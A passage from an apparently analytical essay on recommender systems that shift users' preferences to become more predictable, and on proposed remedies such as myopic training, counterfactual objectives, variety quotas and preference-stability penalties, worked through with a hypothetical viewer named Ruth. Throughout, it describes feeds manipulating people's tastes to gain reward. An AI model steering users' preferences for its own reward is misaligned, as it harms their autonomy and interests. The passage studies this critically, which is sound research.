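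The coin toss is weak evidence, because it rests on a guess about what people would say. It is further complicated by the reverse case, in which people are told that they are already on the machine. Frischmann and Selinger accept that most people would not leave it for an identical real life. Critics explain this as a bias towards the life people already have, while Frischmann and Selinger reply that people are betting that the life they know is free. Either explanation fits both the coin toss and the reverse case. Also, the argument about low expectations concerns people who are easy to satisfy, and they may not be predictable.

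Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin locate the wrong in how a person's preferences come to change. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, they describe manipulation as an outside party deliberately changing someone's preferences without that person's permission, and they object that it reduces autonomy. They also describe how a system can wrong someone by preventing a change he wants, which depends on his *meta-preferences*, or preferences about his own preferences. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A system that kept him from acquiring the taste would trap him in a state he doesn't want.

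Their definition requires a deliberate change, so it doesn't cover the retraining loop that narrowed Ruth's viewing by accident. It might cover a company that noticed the loop and kept it running because it was profitable.

### Settling down by choice

Many things people value, such as practising the cello every evening, giving up drinking and keeping promises, make them easier to predict. Ashton and Franklin mention the psychologist Brian Little, an introvert who acts like an extravert because he wants to teach well. He has lost nothing he wanted to keep, and his students can presumably count on a lively lecture.

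People also get better help when they are understood. Spotify listeners with narrow tastes, for example, gained the most when the service ordered songs by each listener's taste. A friend who knows what Ruth likes can choose a better present for her, and few people would say that staying the same for years has harmed her.

Not every change of taste is suspect. *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes* says that a shift may be benign and come naturally from a person's learning. Its example of a bad shift involves a cooking program that convinces someone to order toast so that it never has to make a cake again. But a person who tries toast and finds that she prefers it has learned something about herself. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) criticizes an earlier work for treating any significant change in preference as manipulation, and *Recognising the importance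 of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) separates permissible change from manipulation.

One way to separate acceptable changes from wrongful ones is to require consent. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system able to foresee how a recommendation would change someone should ask her first, much as film classifications warn viewers before the film starts. Asking afterwards is less reliable because the change itself can produce approval. Alice's assistant, for example, soothed her worries about her diet until she no longer minded eating badly, so she would approve of the change afterwards. Asking beforehand isn't a complete safeguard, because a system could first change what a person wants to want. Ashton and Franklin think this may be harder to do, since people's meta-preferences are more stable than their ordinary preferences, but they say nobody yet knows how hard.

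Knowing about the influence helps less than one might expect. Ruth may understand exactly how autoplay works and still be watching at one in the morning. Ashton and Franklin hold that manipulation need not be hidden.

Changing a person's interests does less harm if she can undo the change. Her old interests might return a few weeks after she leaves the feed, just as most of the effects of Spotify's podcast shelf faded within weeks. But a button that resets her recommendations does little good once she no longer wants to use it.

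It also matters who gains, though profit alone doesn't make influence wrong. A piano teacher does nothing wrong by earning more as her pupils come to love the piano. Zuboff contrasts using search records to improve the search engine, which benefited the people who had produced them, with using them to benefit advertisers. In the second case, the company may have no reason to stop when the change becomes bad for Ruth.

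Consent before the change seems the most important of these tests, because a person who has chosen to settle down can accept the platform's profit and even the loss of some options. Narrowing Ruth's options without her consent wrongs her even if she ends up content, though how badly depends on how much she lost and whether she can get it back. In *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) acknowledge that such harm is difficult to measure and to value.

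### Which premise each remedy attacks

Russell's argument needs four premises: the system's objective includes future reward, its choices change what people prefer, predictable people yield more reward, and the system learns during training to exploit this. A remedy can work by making any one of them false.

Myopic training addresses the first, so it gives the feed no incentive to play the documentary about the cookery school. But a company can still select feeds for their effects over months, and the retraining loop can still narrow a person's tastes by accident. Carroll and colleagues similarly object that systems that don't reason about manipulation can still influence users in systematically undesirable ways. Myopic training also removes the incentive to plan ahead in useful ways, such as exploring what Ruth might like.

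In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a more selective objective that ignores reward gained by changing the user. As Ashton and Franklin describe it, the method examines the causal path through which preferences may change and prevents the algorithm from using anything on that path as a means to an end. The first premise then fails only for later reward that comes through the person's changed tastes.

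A simple version for Ruth would score every later video as if she had never seen the documentary. With γ at 0.9, playing the documentary was worth 8.2 and carrying on as before was worth 5. If the feed gets no credit for her new love of cookery, each later evening counts as 0.5 again. Playing the documentary is then worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5/(1 − 0.9), or 4.6, so the feed scores higher by carrying on as before.

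This removes the feed's incentive to make Ruth more predictable, but it doesn't prevent that from happening. If the documentary were what she most wanted tonight, the feed would play it and her tastes would still narrow. The method also needs an estimate of what she would have wanted otherwise, which nobody can observe. If she were glad of her new taste, a feed that kept scoring videos by her old one would serve her badly.

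Better ways of asking people what they want would undermine the third premise, because if Ruth can tell the feed what she wants tonight, it loses nothing when she changes her mind. Letting her choose between thumbnails does this for one evening, but other questions could cover her longer-term preferences. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests that Meta could ask people how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month, and have its recommenders use the answer. Ashton and Franklin would have the system show a person what it has inferred about her. If it has inferred a love of 1970s musicals, she can confirm this or say that it's wrong, in which case the system can treat the evenings she watched them as an anomaly. Such a correction might have kept the feed from amplifying Ruth's chance run of cookery.

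None of these questions removes the gain from making someone easier to satisfy, and the answers could help a system persuade her.

Required variety can weaken the second and third premises. It pulls a person's taste in several directions, and it limits the reward a feed can get from a narrow taste. Suppose a rule says that half of Ruth's videos must be about football. Before the documentary, she finishes half of her videos. Afterwards she finishes nine in ten cookery videos and one in ten football videos, which is still half overall, so the feed gains nothing from the documentary. If only a fifth must be about football, she finishes 74 per cent, and the gain is 0.24 an evening instead of the 0.4 it would be without a rule.

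A quota would be a burden for people who really do have one interest. A viewer who has always loved only cookery would have to skip every second video. All four remedies that Tang and colleagues tried in 2025 also made recommendations less accurate. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) treats the useful amount of exploration as different for each person, which would spare the cookery lover. But if a feed set Ruth's quota by how much novelty she currently wants, the quota would shrink as her tastes narrowed, and the feed would again gain from narrowing them, which the quota was supposed to prevent.

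### Holding a taste in place

The remaining remedies target the change in preferences directly. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) goes furthest, giving the system the goal of keeping preferences unchanged.

In their model, Ruth's taste is an arrow p of length 1, and each video is another such arrow, q. How much she likes a video is p·q, the cosine of the angle between the two, as in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. After each video, her taste becomes

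p + η(p·q)q

rescaled to length 1, where η sets how easily she changes. If she likes a video, her taste moves towards it, and if she dislikes it, her taste moves away.

When the feed repeats one video, or one kind of video, each showing divides the tangent of the angle between her taste and the video by 1 + η. If η is 0.1 and the angle starts at 60 degrees, her liking starts at 0.5. After ten showings, the angle is about 34 degrees and her liking is 0.83. After thirty, the angle is about 6 degrees and her liking is about 0.995.

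The feed therefore needs very little information about her tastes. It can pick anything she likes even slightly and repeat it until she loves it, and its total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. If it must first determine from noisy reactions which of two contrasting videos she likes, its regret still grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that these conditions reward policies that learn very little about people and change them instead. They also describe a loss of variety they call "mode collapse", in which people who began with slightly different tastes end up with the same taste because each is shown the nearest of a few videos.

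This depends on people never tiring of what they like. Dean and Morgenstern note that when a person gets bored, repetition lowers their liking instead of raising it.

They consider high ratings an unsatisfying goal for a system that can get them so easily. Their alternative scores the feed each evening by p·p₀, where p₀ is Ruth's initial taste. The feed gets the full score of 1 only if her taste hasn't moved. Repeating the video closest to her taste fails, because her taste gradually moves to that video, which lowers the feed's score on every later evening.

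The solution is to mix videos at random so that their pulls cancel out. If one video lies 30 degrees to the left of her taste and another 30 degrees to the right, the feed shows each half of the time. If they lie 20 degrees to one side and 40 to the other, it should show the nearer one about 61 per cent of the time. In general, when the feed shows video i with probability αᵢ, her taste settles in the dominant direction (the leading eigenvector) of the matrix

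Σ αᵢqᵢqᵢᵀ

so the designer chooses probabilities that make this direction her initial taste. It isn't always possible. With two videos 60 degrees to either side, her taste would tip over and end at right angles to where it began.

The proof assumes that each video affects her less than the one before. If she stayed equally impressionable, her taste would never quite settle. The method also requires her initial taste. Dean and Morgenstern show that the feed can in principle calculate this from her exact reactions to a varied enough set of videos, even though each video changes her, but they leave noisy reactions to future work. The feed also earns less reward this way. With the two videos at 30 degrees, her liking stays at about 0.87, while repeating either one would bring it close to 1.

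In this model, Ruth's taste changes only in response to videos, so keeping it still is the same as not interfering. Real people also change for reasons of their own, and Dean and Morgenstern suggest this as an extension. Their goal would then reward interference. Suppose Ruth's taste would have moved 60 degrees over the year on its own. A feed that let it move would score 0.5 at the end of the year, while one that held it in place would score 1 and leave her as steady as the viewer in Russell's argument.

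### What each baseline would permit

Carroll and colleagues saw the same danger in penalizing departures from initial preferences. They didn't want a system that "actively tries to keep the user preferences static", so their penalty also uses the random-feed baseline. The random feed stands in for an ideal that nobody has data on, which is how a person's preferences would develop if she could take in all existing content and fully control how she changed.

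Say Ruth loves cookery now, and a year of random recommendations would have led her to prefer gardening. Each video earns 1 for every version of her taste that it matches. At the end of the year, with every score weighted equally, the feed earns:

| What the feed does | Present plus initial taste | Present plus random-feed taste | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets her move to gardening | 1 | 2 | 2 |
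| Holds her at cookery | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Moves her to true crime | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The feed does best under the initial baseline by keeping Ruth's interests as they are, and under the random baseline by letting them change. When the objective combines all three scores, as Carroll and colleagues' does, the two strategies tie, and a small advantage can decide between them. If Ruth is easier to predict when her interests stay the same, that advantage will lead the feed to keep her on cookery.

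The random baseline is also odd, because a random feed reflects whatever is in the catalogue. If most of the videos were about football, a drift towards football would count as natural.

True crime comes last even if Ruth asked the feed to help her get into it. Ashton and Franklin object to such penalties because some people welcome the changes a recommender causes, and only their meta-preferences can show which changes are welcome. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless systems. They treat a large departure from the baselines as a reason to investigate a system further, which is a more modest use than deciding how people may change.

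Neither baseline reliably stops a feed from making someone steadier. Suppose Ruth is as she was at the start, wanting cookery on half of her evenings and football on the other half, and that she wanted cookery on the first evening. A feed that leaves her alone and always plays cookery earns 0.5 by her present taste, 1 by her initial taste and 0.5 by her taste under a random feed, for a total of 2. If it makes her want cookery every evening, the total rises to 2.5, the same gain of 0.5 as it would get with no penalty. If it makes her want football every evening and plays that instead, the total falls to 1.5. In this case, the penalty affects which taste the feed fixes her on but does not reduce the reward for fixing her.

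The limit on preference shifts in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) could also miss this steadying, but a designer could detect it by limiting changes in the chance that a person wants the same subject two evenings in a row. For Ruth, that chance was zero when she had six interests and never wanted the same one twice running. It rises to about 29 in 30 once she stays with each subject for a month.

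But the same limit would also discourage steadiness that a person chooses. If Ruth asked a feed of music lessons to help her stick with the cello for a year, the feed would comply with the limit more easily by tempting her with the trumpet. A designer who wants to forbid only the steadiness a feed imposes has to ask her how settled she wants to be, before the feed has had much chance to influence her answer.
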